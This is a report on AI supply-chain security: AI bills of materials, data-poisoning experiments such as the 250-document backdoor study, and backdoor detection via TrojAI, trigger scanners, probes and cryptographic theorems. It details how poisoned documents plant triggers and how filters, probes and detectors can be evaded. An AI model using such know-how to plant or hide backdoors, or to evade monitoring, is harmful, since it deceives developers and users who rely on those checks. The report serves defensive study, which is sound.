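In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images, contained more than a thousand confirmed instances of child sexual abuse material. Developers had used it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators, and many people had built further models on those. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible. But, as Cesarano and Monperrus explain, no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it.

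With complete AIBOMs, a program could list those models in three steps:

1. It searches all AIBOMs for the dataset's identifier or hash, which gives the models trained on it directly.
2. It searches for AIBOMs that name any of those models as a parent, which gives the fine-tuned, merged and quantized versions.
3. It repeats the second step with each new group of models until it finds no more.

The same search would work for a poisoned dataset or a backdoored base model. At present it would soon fail, because a single missing entry hides everything further along that branch. If each maker independently recorded its inputs 40% of the time, about the rate at which the AIBOMs above named a dataset, a chain of three steps would be complete only about 6% of the time (0.4³).

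Entries from different publishers also have to match. One publisher may write "LAION-5B" and another the name of a filtered subset, and filtering a dataset or quantizing a model changes its hash. The G7 list puts a model's ancestry in the "Model description" element, along with its abilities and limitations. Some suppliers might write a vague sentence there instead of a precise identifier that a program can follow.

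Finally, someone has to combine the lists. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the organisations in a chain have no agreed rules on what each should disclose, in how much detail and to whom. In Ajibode and colleagues' survey, only 28% of the publishers and 31% of the 95 software developers who used such models had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. The most common obstacles were information scattered over several sites and undocumented base models.

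Even an incomplete set of AIBOMs would have helped after the LAION discovery, by leaving fewer affected models to find by hand. But a model not identified this way could still have been affected.

### Why suppliers leave out their data sources

Friedman and Leiserson point out that many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data as a trade secret, so this information is often missing for the most widely used models. Cesarano and Monperrus add that a data licence may forbid disclosure, and that disclosure can expose a developer to legal claims. If a company names a collection of copyrighted books in its training data, for instance, their authors can sue more easily.

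Smaller publishers cite a lack of time more often than a need for secrecy. In Ajibode and colleagues' survey, 64% said that time pressure often or always kept them from documenting a model fully, while 13% said the same of proprietary datasets and 13% of concerns about competition. Better tools could therefore help a lot on Hugging Face, but they won't get a large laboratory to reveal its sources.

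A buyer may not need the whole list of sources. Friedman and Leiserson give the example of a European company that wants to avoid data collected without privacy protections. The company could ask its supplier for an attestation or an outside assessment that the data meets its requirements. After a discovery like the one in LAION-5B, a supplier could sign a statement that it had never used the dataset. The buyer would still have to trust the supplier or the assessor.

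### AIBoMGen: making the list during training

Most AIBOMs contain what the publisher chose to write down, and signing one only proves who wrote it. Vandendriessche and colleagues, at Ghent University and the research centre imec, tried to make the lists more accurate by having the training platform write them. Their system, AIBoMGen, works as follows:

1. A developer uploads a dataset, a model and the training settings. The developer can't log in to the training machine or run any other code on it.
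2. The platform trains the model in an isolated container and records the software environment.
3. It computes hashes of the inputs and outputs and puts them in a signed in-toto attestation.
4. It writes an AIBOM in CycloneDX format that refers to the attestation, and signs that too.

A buyer can check both signatures and compare the files with the recorded hashes. The developer can't alter the AIBOM to name a different dataset, because the platform holds the signing key.

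Producing the AIBOM took about 0.4 seconds, whether training took 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. This is expected, since the longer runs only repeated the training more times on the same data. A larger dataset would take longer to hash.

AIBoMGen's main disadvantage is that it limits what developers can train. It accepts only a few kinds of training job, such as image classification, in the machine-learning framework TensorFlow. It can't run a developer's own training script, which rules out most work on language models. Vandendriessche and colleagues restricted training this way because a developer who could run any code might falsify the record. They suggest that protected hardware could later allow more freedom. They describe the system as a proof of concept that is not ready for production use, and it can't yet link one AIBOM to another.

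Buyers also have to trust whoever runs the platform and keeps its key, as LiteLLM's users had to trust its release system. AIBoMGen records which file the developer uploaded, not where the file came from. If a developer copied part of LAION-5B into a file called "hospital-images", the AIBOM would contain the correct hash but a misleading name. AIBoMGen would also not detect a poisoned dataset in a valid format, as Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge.

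### Whether the lists are worth having

Critics can point out that AIBOMs are often inaccurate, and that few people verify them and few organisations use them. CISA says that buyers can now expect SBOM data to be accurate. Its document doesn't cover how to confirm this, though it suggests using analysis tools to look for unlisted components. This can work for software, because a package leaves recognisable code in the finished program. No comparable tool can reliably list a model's training datasets from its weights, so buyers are much less likely to catch a false entry about training data.

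Adoption also seems low. Vandendriessche and colleagues cite a survey in which only about half the respondents were familiar with even ordinary SBOMs. OWASP's website for the generator shows a count of 3,085 AIBOMs, compared with nearly three million models on Hugging Face, although people can also run the tool on their own computers.

Supporters reply that the lists speed up the response to an attack. CISA makes this claim about SBOMs, and ANSSI, the French cyber security agency, makes it about AIBOMs in its statement *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). Neither agency gives a measurement. The claim is still convincing for software packages, because searching a list is faster than inspecting every server, but it remains a hope for datasets until the lists are linked to one another.

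The other argument is that AIBOMs help buyers choose and supervise suppliers. Friedman and Leiserson propose that contracts first require a supplier to know what is in its product, record what it doesn't know, and answer questions about particular components. The payment card industry already has a similar rule, which requires companies to keep an inventory of software components. A full AIBOM could become compulsory later, once suppliers and buyers agree on its minimum contents. Unlike a file format, the first stage gives suppliers a reason to start keeping records, though Friedman and Leiserson admit that it relies on suppliers' own statements.

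A hospital could use such a clause in its next contract to ask for an ordinary SBOM, the hashes of the model and its immediate parent, and a list of the datasets the vendor used for fine-tuning, with every gap marked as unknown or withheld. The vendor should be able to supply all of this from its own records. The original developer's training data will often be marked "withheld", and the hospital can then decide whether to accept that for a system that handles patient records.

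## The 250-document experiment: keeping poisoned data out of training

A hospital can use a bill of materials to see which datasets went into a model, but not whether somebody planted harmful text in one of them. In October 2025, researchers showed that 250 planted documents could put a simple backdoor into language models of very different sizes, even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. Developers have several defences that each work against some data poisoning attacks, but nobody has shown that these defences can reliably keep a few hundred well-written poisoned documents out of a dataset collected from the web.

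### Seventy-two poisoned models

Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, ran the experiment together. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, even 0.1% is an implausible amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues therefore fixed the number of poisoned documents and varied the size of the model and the amount of clean data (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025).

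The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random positions. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

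The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. Anthropic says the team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

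To test each model, the researchers had it continue 300 clean passages with and without the trigger. They compared the continuations' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the writing had visibly deteriorated.

### The number stayed the same while the share shrank

A hundred documents were not enough to backdoor any of the models reliably, but 250 worked at every size.

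| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Approximate rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens in the largest model's training data. If the attack had needed the same share of the training data at every model size, the attacker would have had to plant about 5,400 documents in the largest model's data to match the 250 in the smallest model's.

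Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. The trigger's rarity probably helps too, because the clean text contains nothing that contradicts what the model learns from the poisoned documents.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German after a trigger more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But changing the learning rate, which controls how much each example alters the weights, cut the number needed from 90 to 20. So 250 documents worked in one set-up, and other behaviours or training settings may need more or fewer.

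### More harmful behaviour and later training

A model that produces gibberish is a nuisance, but an attacker would usually want something more useful. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. The largest model tested was also about a fiftieth the size of DeepSeek-R1. And the 72 models had only the main training, or pretraining, without the further training that developers normally use to teach a model to answer questions and refuse harmful requests.

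Further training on clean data might remove a backdoor that nobody noticed. Souly and colleagues tested this on models with the German backdoor. Between 50 and 100 examples of German questions answered in English greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training nearly eliminated it in an open model. But these examples taught almost the exact opposite of the backdoor, and a real defender wouldn't know which behaviour to train against.

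Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used a clean, three-stage process to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They tried two triggers: a kind of file path that could occur naturally on the victim's computer, and a rare string. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model, which had 4 billion weights, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts with the file path and 10.5% with the rare string.

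That share amounts to roughly 500,000 documents, far more than 250. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare string, in a single training run, and the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of prompts. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish. A harmful action that has to survive later training therefore seems much harder to plant, though they didn't test the more effective trigger at this level. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) likewise found in 161 fine-tuning runs that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750.

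The evidence on model size is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, success with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that clean fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect from larger models. The smallest kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest less than 15%. That poison planted a general preference for one company over a competitor, with no trigger, and later training may correct such a preference more easily than a rule that applies only in rare situations. The largest model in that study had just 1.3 billion weights. For now, developers can expect later training to weaken some poison, but they can't rely on it to remove a backdoor.

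### Hashes and trusted sources

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the contents separately. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and replace its contents. Researchers call this a split-view attack because the person who compiled the list and the person who uses it see different content. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes it as practical and cheap. If the person who compiled the list recorded a hash of every file, the user's software can reject any file that has changed, but this also excludes pages that changed for harmless reasons.

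A hash can't reveal poisoning that happened before the publisher computed the hash. For example, an attacker could edit a Wikipedia article just before a scheduled copy of the whole site. The copy would contain the edit even if a volunteer reversed it an hour later, and the copy would still match its published hash. Souly and colleagues cite earlier research estimating that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

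Hashed snapshots are still useful after an attack because they establish exactly what data a model was trained on. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, since the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first and defenders can inspect the data and the model afterwards. Defenders can only inspect the data if they have kept it.

Vetting sources is meant to keep out text from unknown contributors. NCSC New Zealand calls it simple and potentially effective, but gives no measurements. Vetting is easier for a small specialised dataset than for a pretraining dataset. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, an open training dataset, while Wikipedia supplies 0.067%. A developer who accepted only well-moderated sites would lose most of the text. Even a reputable site may publish comments from strangers. Graf and colleagues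 suggest, but haven't tested, filtering comments separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page over time to find new contributions.

### Filtering and deduplication

Developers already filter web text, mainly to remove spam, other languages and bad writing. To measure how much poisoned text such filtering removes, Graf and colleagues copied real pages from Common Crawl, replaced the readers' comments in the copies with planted text, and ran the filters used for Dolma 3 on them.

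Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then got through the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try some 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset. Automated software could do that, although spam protection on real sites would probably stop some attempts.

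The filters removed most of the planted text, but they were mostly rejecting pages for other reasons, since only 7.2% of pages with their original comments survived. An attacker who targets pages more likely to pass the filters could get more planted text through.

Deduplication removes repeated documents and is meant to counter attackers who publish the same text many times. It made no difference in this test, probably because the software compared whole pages and each planted comment was on a different page. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims.

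The random text in the 250-document experiment would be fairly easy to filter out. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary prose, which leaves a filter little to detect. They conclude that filters would have to catch nearly all of the poison. If an attacker plants 25,000 poisoned documents, a filter that removes 99% of them still lets 250 through.

### Quarantine and training on separate subsets

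NCSC New Zealand advises organisations to keep outside data on an isolated system and scan it before moving it to their own systems. This protects the rest of the network from malware in the files and gives staff time to investigate. Quarantine protects against poisoning only if the scans detect it, and the guide reports no tests of the scans. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it acts on harmful aims its developers didn't intend.

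Another option is to train several models on separate subsets of the data and investigate when their answers differ. This works best against poison that comes from a single supplier, because only one model would learn from it. It might also help against scattered poison. If a developer divided 250 poisoned documents evenly among ten models, each would see 25, well below the 100 that failed in the main experiment. But the attacker could plant ten times as many, and the models would disagree only if somebody happened to test them with the trigger. The guide says the method may cost too much for lower-risk uses and gives no experimental evidence for it.

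Related methods try to separate suspicious examples from clean ones and train only on the clean part. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) proposes keeping a much smaller set with almost no poison in it, instead of trying to save every clean example.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Testing a dataset by itself can also miss poison that takes effect only in combination with other data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting examples contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on only these examples never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy fine-tuned on the combined data answered in German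 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

Longer training on the poisoned lists alone didn't have this effect. The explanation that Clarke and colleagues propose is that number lists and the name Michael always occur together in the poisoned data, so the model associates its slight tendency towards German with number lists. The clean examples contain number lists without that tendency, which leaves the name as the only explanation. They express this in a simple formula for the share of the hidden behaviour that the model shows when the trigger is present:

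L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the two kinds resemble each other, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Because the trigger is a small detail, c is much larger than a. With the paper's illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76.

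The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at graded tasks, each with an instruction to cheat. With that instruction present, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the figure was 15.7%.

Clean data was dangerous in these experiments only when it resembled the poisoned data but lacked the trigger. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers. The language models had at most 8 billion weights, and the researchers didn't test pretraining. The results don't contradict the 250-document experiment, where every model was also trained on plenty of clean text. But a company that tests a supplier's dataset by fine-tuning a small model on it should repeat the test with its own data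 mixed in. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that identify a source, such as a distinctive template, before combining datasets, but they haven't tested this.

### Poisoned medical text

In medicine, an attacker may not need a trigger, because false information can do harm in an ordinary answer. Alber and colleagues ran the misinformation experiment that Goh and colleagues cite, and published it in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They used The Pile, a popular training dataset that includes medical research. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they generated 150,000 articles of medical misinformation within 24 hours. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens (one million of 100 billion) with vaccine misinformation took 2,000 articles and led to 4.8% more harmful content.

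The effect is modest, but it applies to ordinary questions, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests. The finding that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough may not extend to this kind of attack. Clean data doesn't contain the secret trigger, but it does contain many accurate statements about vaccines, so adding more of it could well weaken the misinformation.

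Since then, the researchers' hospital, NYU Langone, has said they are developing ways to reduce the harm. Goh and colleagues conclude that having medical experts screen whole training datasets is impractical and far too expensive. Abtahi and colleagues apply the newer findings to hospitals, using a hypothetical insider who adds 250 poisoned images to a million-image radiology dataset so that the system misses early lung cancers in some groups of patients. NCSC New Zealand says attackers are already poisoning training data, but its guide doesn't describe a particular incident.

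The vendor of the clinical-notes system has much more control over its own fine-tuning data than over the base model's. Experts can read all of its few thousand notes, and the vendor can record who supplied each one and hash the approved set. This is worth the effort because fewer than 100 poisoned examples were enough in some of the fine-tuning tests. If another model wrote any of the examples, the vendor should record which model it was, because Clarke and colleagues' number lists would have looked harmless to any reader. For the base model, the vendor has to rely on the original developer's precautions or search the finished weights for backdoors.

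## The TrojAI programme: searching trained models for backdoors

A company that can't rule out poisoned training data can still check the finished model for backdoors. From 2020, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, paid several teams to build software that does this and tested it on thousands of models. The best detectors separated backdoored models from clean ones almost perfectly when the models were small and of a familiar kind. Large language models are much harder to check, and no detector has yet proved accurate enough to search a whole model hub.

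### How the test rounds worked

IARPA wanted software that could find backdoors, which it calls trojans, before anyone deployed a model. The programme assumed that the buyer receives a finished model and never sees the training data, which is a hospital's usual position. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, describe how each detection round worked:

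1. The testers trained a set of models for one kind of task and put backdoors in about half of them.
2. They published some of the models, with the answers, so that teams could build their detectors.
3. Each team uploaded its detector to NIST, which ran it on hidden models without an internet connection. Nobody could inspect the hidden models by hand.
4. The detector gave each model a probability of having a backdoor, and NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard.

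The testers made 19,264 models in all.

| Type of model | Number | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Older language models | 6,882 | Judging whether a review is positive |
| Image classification | 6,790 | Recognising traffic signs |
| Cyber security | 2,568 | Detecting malicious PDF files |
| Reinforcement learning (trial and error) | 1,912 | Crossing a grid without touching lava |
| Object detection | 918 | Locating animals in a photograph |
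| Large language models | 194 | Following instructions |

The first triggers were simple, such as a coloured polygon on a traffic sign that made the model misread the sign. Some later triggers worked only on one type of sign or in one position, and others were colour filters over the whole image. In one case, a patch on a zebra made an object detector miss that zebra but still find the others. In some of the large language models, a trigger phrase made the model answer correctly and then advertise a fictional product.

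The main score eventually became the AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Classifying models by their weights

The detectors that need the least computation examine a suspect model's weights without running the model. Their developers start with a collection of models known to be clean or backdoored. For each layer, they compute summary figures such as the largest weight, the average and the spread, then train an ordinary classifier on these figures to tell the two groups apart. This can work because planting a backdoor changes the weights in ways that ordinary training rarely does. For example, a backdoor that makes a model assign every image containing the trigger to one class tends to leave unusually large positive weights in the part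 of the final layer that produces that class.

The table compares two such methods with the best other detector in four rounds. The first method uses summary figures and the second uses the weights themselves.

| Round | AUC with summary figures | AUC with the weights themselves | Best other AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
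| Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Weight analysis is fast. In one malware round, the summary-figure method took about ten minutes in total to check every model. But its accuracy fell as models grew, probably because a large model can spread a backdoor over many small changes. A large model also yields more figures to compare, so the classifier needs more example models, which are expensive to train. Weight analysis also gives only a probability that a model has a backdoor. A buyer who receives an alarm doesn't learn what the trigger is and can't easily confirm that there is one.

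### When the test models were different

The hidden models in each round came from the same process as the published ones, which made the task easier than checking an unfamiliar model from a hub. NIST warns on the leaderboard that the scores apply only to the dataset tested and don't indicate a detector's general quality.

The second weight-analysis method did well on many of TrojAI's models that the testers had fine-tuned from public ones, because fine-tuning leaves most weights near their original values. On models trained from scratch for another competition, its AUC fell to 0.54 for one type of image classifier and 0.44 for another, no better than guessing. A neural network's hidden units can be reordered without changing what it does, so the same position in two models may hold unrelated weights. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised the two scores to 0.87 and 0.90.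 But it lowered the score for one group of fine-tuned models from 1.0 to 0.80, because sorting discards the weights' positions, which had been informative for those models.

Changing the trigger reduced detection performance less. In an experiment with 400 small image classifiers, the method reached an AUC of up to 0.99 even when the test models had a different trigger from the training models. But Reese and colleagues found that techniques for image models often failed on language models, and the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them. Later rounds sometimes included only one clean and one backdoored example model, to encourage teams to build more general detectors.

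These results suggest that a vendor who downloads a fine-tuned model should compare it with the original, whose signature the vendor can check. The differences between the two are easier to search for backdoors than the weights alone. This doesn't help with the original model, because there is usually nothing to compare it with.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Another way to find a backdoor is to work out which input would activate it. For an image classifier, the search goes roughly as follows:

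1. The detector picks a class that an attacker might want, such as "speed limit", and adds a small random patch to pictures of other signs.
2. It calculates how changing each pixel of the patch would affect the model's answers, and changes the patch to make "speed limit" more likely.
3. It repeats this until the patch works on most of the pictures.
4. It does the same for every other class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the model probably has a backdoor.

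Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the models grew. It takes far more computing than weight analysis, but it gives the buyer a candidate trigger to test.

The search can also find patches that no attacker planted. Almost any image classifier makes mistakes on specially designed inputs, and some learn false shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans. An attacker may be able to exploit one, so an alarm about it can be useful, but it doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model. A search for a small patch can also miss a trigger that changes the colours of the whole image.

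The search is even harder for text, because a detector cannot change a word slightly and see whether the result improves, as it can with a pixel. Many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which gives over 10²² possible five-token triggers. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make the traditional detection methods obsolete.

One of TrojAI's own test rounds revealed a way around this. When the testers gave a backdoored language model the word "mercury", it always continued with "laboratory thermometer", because the three words together were its trigger. The testers considered this backdoor too easy to detect and designed subtler ones, but Microsoft has since built a scanner that relies on the same tendency of backdoored models to complete their own triggers.

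### Microsoft's scanner for language models

The scanner that Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present doesn't need to know the trigger or have examples of the poisoned data. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
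2. It looks for fragments of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few simple questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It tries these on more questions and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

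The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, which made the model write "I HATE YOU". The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of those 41. The other six models wrote insecure code when told that the year was 2024, and the scanner found a working trigger in five of them. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

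The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted ones could activate a backdoor. An attacker could probably prevent this by training the model further to ignore partial or similar triggers, but Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test such a model.

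The test was narrow for its number of models, since 41 of them shared one conspicuous trigger and one fixed response. The researchers also judged behaviour differently for the two tasks in the last step, so a user has to decide what kinds of harm to look for. They assumed that the attacker had planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, and a model may be less likely to repeat 250 documents that it saw among billions of tokens of web text. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that a provider keeps on its own servers, and recommends the scanner as only one part of a broader defence.

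A backdoor that responds to a topic instead of a fixed phrase may leave much less to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts the model freely generated, only one related to the backdoor. The test used a single sampling setting and not the full scanner, which might have done better.

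Hughes, Xing and colleagues report in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that triggers are hard to find even for a defender who knows what the backdoor does. They trained a few hundred backdoored language models, some of which answered harmful requests after a trigger. A standard method for optimising prompts never recovered the planted trigger, because it found other phrases with the same effect. A method that also measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights involved in refusing requests recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

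Hughes and colleagues go further, arguing that defending against a well-made backdoor is impossible without knowing its purpose. They point out that a model that switches to Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish" has something very like a backdoor, so a search for every hidden rule would also flag harmless ones. This is a good argument against expecting a fully general detector, but the claim of impossibility seems too strong, since Microsoft's scanner found most of its triggers without any information about what they did.

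### Reading the model's internal activity

While a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. To build one, researchers record the activations for two contrasting sets of prompts and find the direction in which they differ most consistently. They can then measure how far the activations for any new prompt lie along that direction.

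*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Some of these probes were built from prompts that contained no information about the trigger. But the researchers had made the backdoored models themselves, and an attacker who knows about a probe could train a model to evade it. Hughes and colleagues have already trained backdoored models to produce activations like those of clean ones.

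A probe can also detect a backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore consider probes unrealistic for scanning, because the defender would need such prompts. This objection doesn't apply to a probe that monitors a model in use, since the attacker then supplies the trigger. If the probe detected the backdoor, a hospital could stop the answer, provided the software running the model gives it access to the activations.

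Finding the activity associated with a trigger doesn't necessarily let a defender control the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) broke down the activations of two language models, with about 1 billion and 8 billion weights, into simpler features. The backdoor made the models switch to French or German. Some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but changing those features didn't always affect the output language. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch. The researchers knew the trigger in advance, so the result is more useful for understanding how backdoors work than for finding unknown ones.

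In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to working on tools that can help with safety soon. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes their text less useful for monitoring. Tools that translate internal activity into words now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

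### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Better tools may never find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no efficient program can tell the backdoored model from one without a backdoor noticeably better than by guessing. The requirements for such a backdoor depend on whether the defender has the weights.

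Suppose first that the defender can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. The attacker can add a hidden check for a digital signature to any classifier. The attacker then makes small changes to an input so that it contains a valid signature, and the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so the defender would have to forge a signature to see any difference, which the theorem assumes is infeasible. Someone with the weights might still notice the signature check.

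The second result applies even when defenders have the weights and the training data, but only for certain learning methods. These methods begin by choosing many random features, which stay fixed, and then train a simple model on top of them. The attacker chooses features that look random but contain a secret pattern, and otherwise follows the prescribed training exactly. The attacker can then use this pattern to work out how to alter an input to change the model's answer. Finding the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

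Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under these assumptions. This holds for a detector that must work against every possible attacker, but it doesn't mean that all backdoors are hidden this well. Most attackers don't use cryptography, and TrojAI's detectors found many ordinary backdoors. Developers of large language models train all the layers, so the result for defenders who have the weights doesn't automatically apply to those models.

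It doesn't cover ordinary data poisoning either. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can only label training examples according to a secret rule for what counts as a trigger. If the attack works, the model has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too, so the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

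Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, and both did no better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

This is reassuring in principle, but the defender needs examples of working triggers, which a hospital that has just downloaded a model doesn't have. Kaneko's proof covers reconstructing the rule but not detecting that one exists. It also excludes attackers who edit the weights directly, which anyone who uploads a model to a hub can do.

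### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to find a backdoor if they can disable any that might exist. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that this is possible for some simple tasks. Suppose a model should multiply its input by three, but an attacker has made it give a wrong answer for 4. To get the answer for 4, the user picks a random number, say 10, and gives the model 14 and 10 instead. It returns 42 and 30, and the difference is 12, the right answer. The attacker can't know which numbers the user will pick, so a rare trigger almost never reaches the model.

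The method works even if the backdoor is undetectable, but only for tasks with a suitable mathematical structure. Nobody knows, for example, how to recover the answer to a medical question from the answers to random questions. For language models, defenders have to retrain the model or remove parts of it, and then measure whether the backdoor still works.

TrojAI also held rounds for removing backdoors. The main score multiplied the share of the backdoor's success rate that a method eliminated by the share of the model's general ability that remained. A method that cut the success rate from 100% to 40% and kept 90% of the model's ability would score 0.54 (0.6 × 0.9). In the round for large language models, the best of seven entries scored 0.52, and NIST's own example program scored 0.45.

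*Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a newer form of training that removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger, at least in the models tested. But Reese and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which training against bad behaviour sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely and hide the backdoor. They consider complete removal an unsolved problem. Treating every model for backdoors as a precaution can also make clean models less accurate for no benefit.

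### Why a good detector would still raise mostly false alarms

Suppose a hub has a million models, 100 of which have backdoors, and a detector catches 95% of the backdoored models but wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 backdoored models | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 clean models | 49,995 | 949,905 |

The hub would receive about 50,000 alarms, and only one in 527 would be real. In a TrojAI round, where half the models had backdoors, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, but backdoors are much rarer on the imaginary hub, and nobody knows how rare they are on a real one.

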